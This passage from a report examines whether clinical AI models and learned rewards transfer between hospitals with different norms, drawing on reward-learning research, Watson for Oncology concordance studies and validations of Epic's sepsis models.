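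Transfer is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a proposed reward adds a bonus whenever a patient enters intensive care and subtracts it when the patient leaves. These changes cancel out over time, so the best actions stay the same. But if the reward attaches the expected bonus to each action, it depends on how likely each action is to lead to intensive care at A. Those probabilities differ at B, so the bonuses no longer cancel and following the reward can lead to the wrong actions.

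Earlier work showed that observing experts with the same aims in two environments can resolve this ambiguity if the environments differ in the right way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition is too weak when data are limited. In their example, an expert wants to be in state 1 rather than state 0. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and hardly any in the second, so the expert's behaviour fits the opposite preference almost equally well. A system that learned the opposite preference would do badly in a third environment where actions can determine the next state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much the environments differ and guarantee transfer only when the difference is large enough.

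Something similar could happen at A if staff can move a deteriorating patient from the ward to intensive care within minutes. The first decision about where to place the patient then matters little, so it is weak evidence of how much A's specialists value early admission to intensive care. That value becomes important at B if the same move takes hours there.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the environments in which to observe the expert. Their method first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to provide the most new information about the reward. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn equally transferable rewards. A could do something similar by asking its specialists what they would do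 in hypothetical cases, such as having one bed left or no senior doctor on the ward overnight.

Both papers assume that the expert has the same reward in every environment, so they are about applying one group's aims at a site with different constraints. They provide no evidence about a hospital whose doctors have different aims.

### When the cases and the people both change

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new examples for a larger model. They asked whether the larger model would outperform the small one on other collections as well as on the one used for training.

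Accuracy gains on the training collection poorly predicted gains on other collections. A larger Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of helpfulness preferences, was more accurate than its teacher by 1.74 percentage points on UltraFeedback, 5.79 points on a second helpfulness collection, and only 0.60 points on a third.

Le and colleagues suspected that training had replaced generally useful features in the larger model with features peculiar to the source data. They introduced ANCHOR, which penalises the model for moving its internal representations too far from where they were before this training. ANCHOR increased the gain on the source collection to 2.32 points and the gains on other collections to 6.01 and 4.41. ANCHOR did not always work. With another family of models and a different source collection, the larger model was 0.33 points better than its teacher on the source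 collection but 2.61 points worse on one of the others.

On new collections, ordinary weak-to-strong training fell 6.37 points short of the ceiling set by large models trained on original labels. The researchers attribute only 1.15 of these points to the small teacher's mistakes. The remaining 5.2 or so would have persisted even with the source's original labels, so more careful labelling at A might not help B much. The collections differ in prompts, response styles, labelling procedures and preferences all at once, so the study cannot show how much of the loss comes from differences in norms.

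Economists face a similar problem when they use one group's choices to predict another's. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) collected data from 44 groups of people who had said what guaranteed payment they valued as much as a given lottery. The researchers compared economic theories of choice with machine-learning methods, which fit whatever pattern they find. Within a group, the machine-learning methods were slightly better. The error of cumulative prospect theory, a model with four adjustable numbers, was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

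The researchers then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. They divided each transfer error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The 81% forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods can transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest does much worse when transfer goes badly.

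Such an interval describes one further group, assuming it is like a random draw from the same population as the others. A consortium of ten hospitals could use the same method by training a model at each hospital and testing it at the other nine. By Andrews and colleagues' formula, the largest of these 90 errors would have about an 82% chance of being an upper limit on the error at an eleventh hospital, for a model chosen at random from the ten. B could not rely on this limit if the ten were all large teaching hospitals.

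*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) also compared structured and flexible models of choices between lotteries. Seror's model combines 12 simple rules, such as choosing the lottery whose worst outcome is better, and the weight on each rule depends on the lotteries on offer. Seror trained several models on one large dataset and tested them, without adjustment, on another with different people and lotteries.

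| Model | Average squared error at home | Average squared error on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 |
| Random rule model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 |
| Context-dependent neural network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 |
| Neural version of expected utility | 0.0222 | 0.0318 |

The mixture of theories was the best of these models on the original data and by far the worst on the new data. Simple rules seem to have helped models transfer, but they don't fully explain the results, because the context-dependent network has very little built-in structure and transferred almost as well. Since both the people and the lotteries changed, the test cannot show which change caused the mixture of theories to fail.

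### The same cases judged by other people

Andrews and colleagues could separate these two changes for part of their data. Thirty of their groups came from a study of 30 countries. People in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the other valued 23 of those. In this subset, the advantage of the economic models largely disappeared, and the intervals for raw transfer error were indistinguishable across methods.

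They explain the result with a small example. One group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and another values the same lottery at $4. Expected utility theory and a simple decision tree, both fitted to the first group, predict $3 for the second group, which is $1 too low. A third group values a new lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.80, while the decision tree still predicts $3. The theory helps with the new lottery because it relates one lottery to another, but it doesn't describe how the second group differs from the first.

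A well-structured reward model learned at A could likewise help B with unfamiliar patients and plans, but no model structure can supply B's norms. For those, B would need information about its own doctors, or a measured factor that explains how the two sites' norms differ and makes a transport formula possible.

Two studies of other populations suggest that such information can help. *PALMs* (2026) predicts people's preferences using written rationales about matters such as their values and cultural norms. Without any training on that task, it did better than the comparison methods in all five countries tested. In Brazil, its accuracy was 68.70%, compared with 59.34%. In *CRISP* (2026), reward models trained on culture-specific preferences chose more appropriate responses to social situations than general reward models did, although the strongest general models were much larger. These studies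 compare a general model with a better-informed one, so they do not show how well one community's preferences predict another's.

B could test that directly by asking its doctors to compare some of the pairs of plans that A's specialists have already compared. If B's doctors disagreed with A's specialists much more often than the specialists disagreed with one another, fine-tuning the model on the preferences of B's doctors would be worth considering.

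## Judging agreement with local experts: Watson for Oncology

Hospital B's estimates only narrow down how often A's model and B's doctors might disagree. To measure how often they do, B needs to have A's model and its own doctors judge the same patients. Hospitals in at least six countries made this comparison with Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer system. Watson learned its recommendations from doctors at one New York hospital, so the comparisons show how well one institution's judgments suited other hospitals.

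### How Watson learned

Watson was trained on the judgments of a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer with three oncologists and five IBM engineers. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the oncologists had little evidence for any option but still had to decide what Watson should recommend. Later sessions used the hospital's real cases. This trained Watson on the doctors' treatment preferences rather than on data about how long patients lived. It searched medical journals only to find studies to display beside a recommendation.

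Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hospital's experts scored Watson's answers to more than 550 breast cancer test cases, and that the scores went back into the system.

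Concordance is the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of a site's own experts. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers usually measured concordance by looking up the local doctors' choice in Watson's list. A strict rule counts the choice as a match only if it is listed as "recommended". The broad rule, which most studies used for their main result, also accepts "for consideration". Both rules count a treatment missing from the list as a mismatch.

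More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology at the time of STAT's investigation. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* does not include Watson for Oncology in its list of products. An analyst told EnterpriseAI (2022) that the division was "supposed to be the crown jewel" of the Watson line. Francisco Partners named the new company Merative, according to Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*.

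### How the matching rule changes the result

In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared Watson's advice with the treatment of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital. Only five had received a treatment that Watson recommended, so concordance was 3% under the strict rule. Under the broad rule it was 73.3%. Another 28 patients had received icotinib or nedaplatin, which Chinese regulators had approved but American ones had not. When Yao and colleagues counted these as matches for similar drugs on Watson's list, concordance rose to 90.3%.

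The 3% is misleading because the researchers compared treatments that doctors chose between 2014 and 2018 with the recommendations of a 2019 version of Watson, which included immunotherapy drugs that the doctors could not yet prescribe. The 90.3% is also doubtful because it counts nedaplatin as a match for cisplatin. That is reasonable if the two drugs are interchangeable, but Yao and colleagues also write that nedaplatin has fewer toxic effects and that patients survive longer on it. If so, doctors who chose nedaplatin disagreed with Watson for a good reason.

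The choice of rule mattered at other hospitals too. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, compared Watson with the tumour board at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, a group of specialists who agree on treatment for individual patients. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) and *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which covered gastric (stomach) cancer, both came from Gachon University's hospital in South Korea. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied gastric cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China.

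| Hospital and cancer | Patients | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Gachon, colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Gachon, gastric | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Qingdao, gastric | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Beijing, lung | 165 | 3.0% | 73.3% |

The two gastric cancer studies report nearly the same agreement rate under the strict rule but differ by 33 percentage points under the broad one. Much of the gap comes from one drug combination, S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which 55 of the Qingdao patients received and Watson did not offer. Counting it as a match would raise Qingdao's figure to 77.9%.

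Reports on Manipal's 638 patients give three different agreement rates. The team reported 90% at a conference in 2016, according to Targeted Oncology's *Computer Program Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*. Tian and colleagues report that agreement was 77% at first and rose to 93% after a blinded second review of the mismatches. A second review makes sense if treatments have changed since the first decision, but reviewing only the mismatches can raise agreement and never lower it. Some of the original matches were probably close calls that would have become mismatches if the board had reviewed them too. IBM staff also co-wrote the paper.

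### A blinded comparison in Bangkok and a small one in Copenhagen

A study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok used a better design. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments the hospital's doctors had chosen. The two treatments were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

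Of the 313 pairs, the panel rejected Watson's treatment in 75 (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%). Each count includes 28 pairs in which it rejected both. When it accepted both but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the hospital's 14 times. A simple comparison of the two treatments would have shown 53% agreement and made every mismatch look like an error by Watson.

"Acceptable" meant consistent with Bumrungrad's practice, so even this study measured fit with a local norm rather than quality of care. The panel met in 2019 to judge treatments from 2017 and 2018, some of which were out of date by then. The study, which IBM paid for, also included only cases for which Watson offered a treatment available in Thailand, which removed a common reason for disagreement.

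Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 cases in 2017. The hospital's oncologists fully agreed with about a third of the recommendations, partly agreed with another third, and considered the rest seriously wrong. The hospital dropped the project.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*. Concordance was 81.52% among 1,807 patients under the broad rule and 52.74% among 2,463 under the strict one. The first figure omits a Korean study of 656 patients because Zhou and colleagues did not have its separate counts for "for consideration". A later review lists that study's broad concordance as 65.8%, and including it would lower the average to about 77%. The average also depends heavily on two Indian studies led by Somashekhar, which supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients.

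The later review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 Watson studies and does not pool them because they differed too much. It gives the range of concordance as 23.2% to 95.83%, although its table includes a figure of 11.9% for 42 patients with gastric cancer. The 11.9% comes from the same Chinese study as the 95.83%, which was for 24 patients with ovarian cancer. A system can therefore agree with local practice in nearly all cases of one disease and in very few cases of another.

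Systems built as decision trees from written guidelines mostly did better. One, EasyOncology, matched tumour board decisions for 99% of 1,873 German patients with prostate cancer. In one colorectal cancer study of another system, Oncoguide, 92% of the mismatches were cases for which the guideline had no recommendation. The review also covers 15 studies of language models. Among those that reported a percentage, concordance ranged from 16% to 93%. Most of the 15 tested early versions of ChatGPT on fewer than 100 patients, so they are a poor guide to current models.

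### Why local doctors chose differently

The table sorts the causes that the studies report and marks which are differences of norm.

| Cause | Example | Is it a difference of norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug access and reimbursement | China had not yet approved a class of breast cancer drugs that Watson recommended | No, it is a constraint |
| Guidelines | After stomach surgery, Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiotherapy, while Gachon's board used the drug S-1 alone | Yes, usually |
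| Weighing of evidence | Danish oncologists thought Watson relied too much on American studies | Yes, though evidence could settle part of it |
| Patient choice | Some patients at Gachon wanted to join a clinical trial | No, unless hospitals differ in how far they follow patients' wishes |
| Patient biology | A mutation that affects drug choice occurred in 26% of the Beijing lung patients, compared with about 15% in Europe and America | No, it is covariate shift if the record includes the mutation |

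Access to drugs can explain much of the disagreement. In a Chinese study reviewed by Wu and colleagues, Watson agreed with the tumour board on treatment for only 27.5% of 102 patients with metastatic breast cancer. Unapproved drugs accounted for 40.5% of the mismatches. Another 43.2% arose because Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug where the board preferred a combination, which looks much more like a difference in norms.

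Removing a constraint can also reduce agreement. Korean doctors and Watson agreed on 64.2% of patients with metastatic colorectal cancer before national insurance began to cover newer biologic drugs, and on 20.3% afterwards. The doctors had switched to the new drugs, while Watson still recommended older ones. Some of the earlier agreement was probably accidental, because the doctors had used the older drugs when insurance didn't cover the newer ones.

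The cause of a mismatch is not always obvious from the treatments. Choi and colleagues sorted all 38 of their mismatches under the strict rule. In 19, the board chose S-1 alone, which is routine in Korea but not in the United States. In 11, it chose a different drug combination for metastatic cancer. The paper explains elsewhere that Korean insurance did not cover Watson's combinations, so these 11 choices may not reflect the board's preference. Three patients refused a drug because of its cost, three wanted to join a trial and two had complicated medical histories. Insurance and cost may therefore explain 14 mismatches, not just the three refusals. These counts are rough, because the paper describes the 11 patients as having HER2-positive tumours, but another of its tables lists only five such patients among the mismatches.

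Kim and colleagues found the clearest sign of a difference in norms when they compared the Gachon board's and Watson's choices with the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. The board's choice complied with the guidelines for 97.1% of patients and Watson's for 88.4%, but the board had chosen Watson's recommended treatment for only 46.4%. The guidelines often allow several treatments, and the doctors in Korea and New York ranked them differently. Some of this difference may reflect Korean insurance, which did not cover all of the drugs.

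Norms probably also differ on how to treat older patients. At Manipal, overall agreement was 93%, but the odds of agreement for patients aged 75 and over were less than a hundredth of those for the youngest group. Oncologists at the New Jersey cancer centre that McNamara and colleagues studied noticed that Watson recommended more aggressive treatment for older women than they preferred. A high overall figure could be similarly misleading for Hospital B, whose doctors differ from A's mainly over the very old.

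The New Jersey study also included a breast cancer specialist who had once worked at Sloan Kettering. Her choices matched Watson's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues. We would expect this if Watson's recommendations reflected that hospital's habits, but with only three specialists the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why agreement is not evidence of good care

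IBM advertised high concordance as a sign that Watson worked. Tupasela and Di Nucci, in a 2020 critique that Suwanvecho and colleagues cite, object that concordance does not measure what happens to patients. They consider four situations. If Watson and the doctors agree, they may both have chosen the best treatment, and Watson has only confirmed what the doctors knew. They may also both have chosen a poor one, and the agreement gives the doctors false confidence. If they disagree, either Watson or the doctors may be right. A hospital cannot tell from its concordance rate which of these situations it is in.

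This objection to IBM's advertising is sound, but concordance is still a reasonable test for a hospital that wants a model to judge as its own doctors do. Mismatches also show which cases are worth reviewing, as the blinded panel in Bangkok found.

Agreement can be highest where doctors are least able to judge the advice. According to Scientific American, doctors at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nobody there could judge the suggestions independently, so the high agreement is no evidence that they were right, although patients there may have benefited more than anywhere else. The hospital used a version of Watson that Bumrungrad had adapted with local treatments. Bumrungrad's own doctors saw little point in a system that repeated their own practice back to them.

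McNamara and colleagues also tested whether Watson could help oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer. These oncologists chose a treatment that Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration" 75.5% of the time before seeing its advice and 95.3% of the time afterwards. The specialists hardly changed their choices. McNamara and colleagues call the non-specialists' increase an improvement, but their agreement with Watson would have risen just as much if its advice had been bad and they had followed it.

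### Did patients live longer when their treatment matched Watson's?

Three Chinese studies report better survival among patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice. In Qingdao, gastric cancer patients whose treatment matched under the broad rule survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, followed 175 patients in Wenzhou and found that patients whose treatment did not match had 2.8 times the risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% concordance among 250 patients in Shanghai and better survival in the matching group.

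Doctors in Qingdao and Wenzhou had chosen the treatments without Watson, and researchers entered the cases into it afterwards. Hospitals would have a strong reason to follow Watson if the matching treatments caused the longer survival, but the patients who happened to receive them differed from the rest in other ways. In Wenzhou, 87.5% of patients with stage I cancer had a match, compared with 47.1% of those with stage IV, who would have died sooner on any treatment.

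Adjusting for stage did not remove the association. In Qingdao, the risk of death in the matching group was 0.31 times that of the other group before adjustment and 0.37 times afterwards, so the recorded differences between the groups explain little of the association. Neither study adjusted for what patients could afford. Mao and colleagues suggest that some patients with advanced cancer gave up treatment or chose cheaper drugs because of the cost. Such patients may also have had worse food and nursing, and less follow-up care. The Wenzhou study followed patients for no more than three years and recorded few deaths.

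The Qingdao result has another weakness. Of the 107 patients without a match, 55 received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues themselves describe as similarly safe and effective. If those 55 survived as long as the matching group, the other 52 must have survived only about two months on average for the group's average to be 16.4 months. That is hard to believe, so something other than the choice of drugs probably shortened survival. Survival also did not differ significantly between the two groups among patients with stage IV cancer.

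### How Hospital B can run its own check

Hospital B should draw the patients at random from its recent emergency cases, without excluding those the model cannot handle. The Qingdao team excluded 63 patients because they were outside Watson's scope. Counting them as mismatches would have lowered concordance from 54.5% to 43%. B should also use one version of the model throughout and have its doctors judge by current practice, so that changes in treatment are not mistaken for differences of opinion.

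The doctors must record their judgments before they see the model's. The New Jersey oncologists outside the breast specialty changed 39% of their decisions after seeing Watson's advice, so any agreement measured at that point would have been partly due to Watson's influence. Choi and colleagues write that the Gachon board took Watson's options into account in its final decision, which may have raised the agreement they measured. The labelling form should define "admit" and state how many beds to assume are free, so that a bed shortage is not counted as a difference in norms.

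B also has to decide in advance what counts as a match. This is clear when the choice is between "admit" and "ward", but less so for care plans. If the model recommends full intensive care for the 88-year-old woman and B's doctor chooses a two-day trial of intensive care, B could reasonably count this as a match or a mismatch, but it should not decide after seeing which gives the better result. If B is unsure, it can report the agreement rate both ways, as the Korean studies did.

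### Comparing the model with a second local doctor

As with A's specialists, the baseline is how often B's own doctors agree with each other. Two doctors should therefore judge every patient independently, and B should compare their answers using the same matching rule it uses for the model. If the model may list several acceptable plans, each doctor should be allowed to as well, because a longer list is easier to match.

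The New Jersey study shows why this comparison is needed. Seven of its 88 cases accounted for 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. In five of those seven, the specialists who rejected Watson's advice also disagreed with one another about what to do instead, so there was no consensus for Watson to match.

B can ask a panel to judge both recommendations in each mismatch without knowing their source, as Bumrungrad did. The panel should give its reasons before it learns which recommendation was the model's, and sort those reasons into causes like the ones in the table above. It should also review a random sample of the matches, since the model and the doctors may have made the same mistake.

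### How many patients are enough

If a share p of n randomly chosen patients match, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose ten of the 31 Danish cases matched. Concordance would then be 32%, with a margin of roughly 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 16% to 49%. Even the top of that range is far below Manipal's 93%. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, but the matching rule might explain part of it, because counting partial matches would roughly double the Danish figure.

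| Patients judged | Margin if 50% match | Margin if 80% match |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 18 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 8 points |
| 250 | 6 points | 5 points |
| 600 | 4 points | 3 points |

About 250 patients would therefore give B a useful overall figure. But only about 62 of them would be over 85, and the margin of error for that group would be 10 points even if 80% matched. Since B expects most disagreement in that group, it should include more of its oldest patients, report their results separately and weight them by their true share of patients in the overall figure.

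B also needs a margin of error for the comparison between the model and B's doctors. Suppose that in a simple random sample of 250 patients, B's two doctors agree with each other on 82%, and the model agrees with each of them on 76%, a shortfall of 6 points. B can use a computer to draw 250 patients from the sample thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculate the shortfall each time. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 1 to 11 points. If B had decided beforehand to tolerate a shortfall of up to 5 points, it could not tell whether the model was within that limit, and its doctors would have to judge more patients.

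## Testing against outcomes at several hospitals

Even if A's model agreed perfectly with B's doctors, B would not know whether the patients did well. B might prefer a model that predicts patients' risk, to which it can apply its own threshold. External validation compares such a model's predictions with what happened to patients at other hospitals. Researchers have done this many times for models that warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. The outcomes in these studies often depend on doctors' habits too, so testing against them does not fully remove the problem of norms.

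### Discrimination, calibration and usefulness

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random one without it. If B's doctors diagnosed half as many cases of every kind as A's, the ranking would stay the same and the AUC would hardly change. The AUC would fall if B's doctors diagnosed different patients, or if a recorded fact, such as the use of a line to monitor blood pressure, meant something different at B.

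The AUC can also fall when practice is identical. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Intensive care patients are nearly all very ill, so ranking them by risk is harder.

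Calibration is better at revealing a uniform difference in practice. If B's doctors diagnosed half as many cases of every kind, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have the diagnosis. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of heart disease risk that ranked people about equally well. One overestimated the risk, so at a cut-off of 20% it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the other. But measuring calibration does not identify the cause of a mismatch. B's patients might be healthier in ways the record omits, or B's doctors might look for the condition less often.

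Clinical usefulness depends on what a hospital does with the predictions and how it weighs the two kinds of error. A common measure is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold. With A's threshold of 0.10, a false alarm cancels one ninth of a correct alert. With B's threshold of 0.30, it cancels three sevenths. A little algebra shows that alerts beat having no alerts only if the share of alerts that are correct is above t. If 20% of alerts are correct, the model is worth using by A's values and worse than nothing by B's, even if it performs identically at both hospitals.

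### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scored every inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, several times an hour. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

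Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. It also missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

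Epic objected to the researchers' cut-off score of 6. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic itself recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8. The choice of cut-off does not affect the AUC.

One hospital's result could be peculiar to that hospital. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues reported on nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained each hospital's figures from Lyons and colleagues. Each column below shows one hospital.

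| Share of encounters with sepsis | 12.1% | 12.0% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The model was barely better than guessing at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that it also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. This would be a difference in patients rather than norms. The sepsis rate does not fully explain the model's performance, since the AUC was lower at a hospital with a rate of 6.5% (0.60) than at one with a rate of 8.2% (0.70).

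Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got an average AUC of 0.65. All 11 results were below Epic's range.

### When the outcome records what doctors did

Singh traces the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians recognised as sepsis and when they recognised them. Its training labels came from the hospitals' ordering and billing habits, although nobody there had set out to label cases.

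Singh thinks Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, but he does not think the company's analysis was wrong. Dutta and colleagues cite another validation, based on diagnosis codes, with an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study used different patients, so the codes may not be the only reason for the higher figure.

Kamran and colleagues examined the timing of the model's predictions in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders.

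| Predictions counted | Epic's model, AUC | Simple model, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only those before doctors ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In about 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a prescription could raise the score of a patient whose doctor already suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data probably encode clinicians' suspicion unintentionally.

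Reliance on doctors' orders can explain only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model also fell, by 9 points compared with 15 for Epic's model, because predicting sepsis earlier means working with less information. The 6-point difference roughly indicates how much Epic's model depended on the doctors. Whatever the reason for the drop, an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is of little use.

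A definition built on doctors' actions also makes hospitals hard to compare. Sepsis-3, a common research definition, requires failing organs and a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients at Hospital A and 100 at Hospital B have the same infections and failing organs, but doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 90 patients at A and only 60 at B. The records will then show 90 cases at A and 60 at B, and a model that is well calibrated at A will seem to overestimate the risk at B by 50%. If B adjusted the model to match its own records, the model would give equally sick patients lower risk estimates because B's doctors look for sepsis less often.

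The choice of definition can matter as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta and colleagues scored the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions.

| Definition of sepsis | Share of encounters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Based on Medicare's rules for hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Disease surveillance, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.0% | 0.85 |

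Neither the patients nor the model's scores changed, yet the AUC varied by 9 points.

Another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, is closer to Hospital B's concern because it predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and transfer is the kind of decision on which A and B differ. In figures that Patel and colleagues collected from the Yale New Haven system, 2.1% of patients died at each of two hospitals, but 1.3% went to intensive care at one and 5.1% at the other. The second hospital may have had sicker patients and saved more of them, or it may have transferred patients more readily. If B has few beds and few transfers, the index will seem to raise many false alarms there, including some for patients whom A would have transferred.

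B could test a model against deaths alone, which need no doctor's judgment to record. But whether a patient dies depends partly on the treatment, and very old patients may have chosen not to have intensive care.

### A version fitted to each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system fits to its own past records. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had already fitted the model. They used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout and excluded predictions made after a patient had met it. For each system, they found the cut-off that caught 60% of cases.

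| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every hospital. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also relied less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop in AUC for predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but under Sepsis-3 the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before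 the first lactate test.

The model's results still differed between hospitals after local fitting. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The model again did worse at the large referral centres, which treat more complicated patients.

The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan they made up 30% of all cases (last column of the table), so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

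The value of the alerts depends on the threshold. At all four systems, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis is between 0.10 and 0.30, so a hospital that weights errors as A does would welcome the alerts and one that weights them as B does would not. B might well accept a lower threshold for a quick bedside check than for a bed in intensive care, though. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that the model had a net benefit only at low thresholds.

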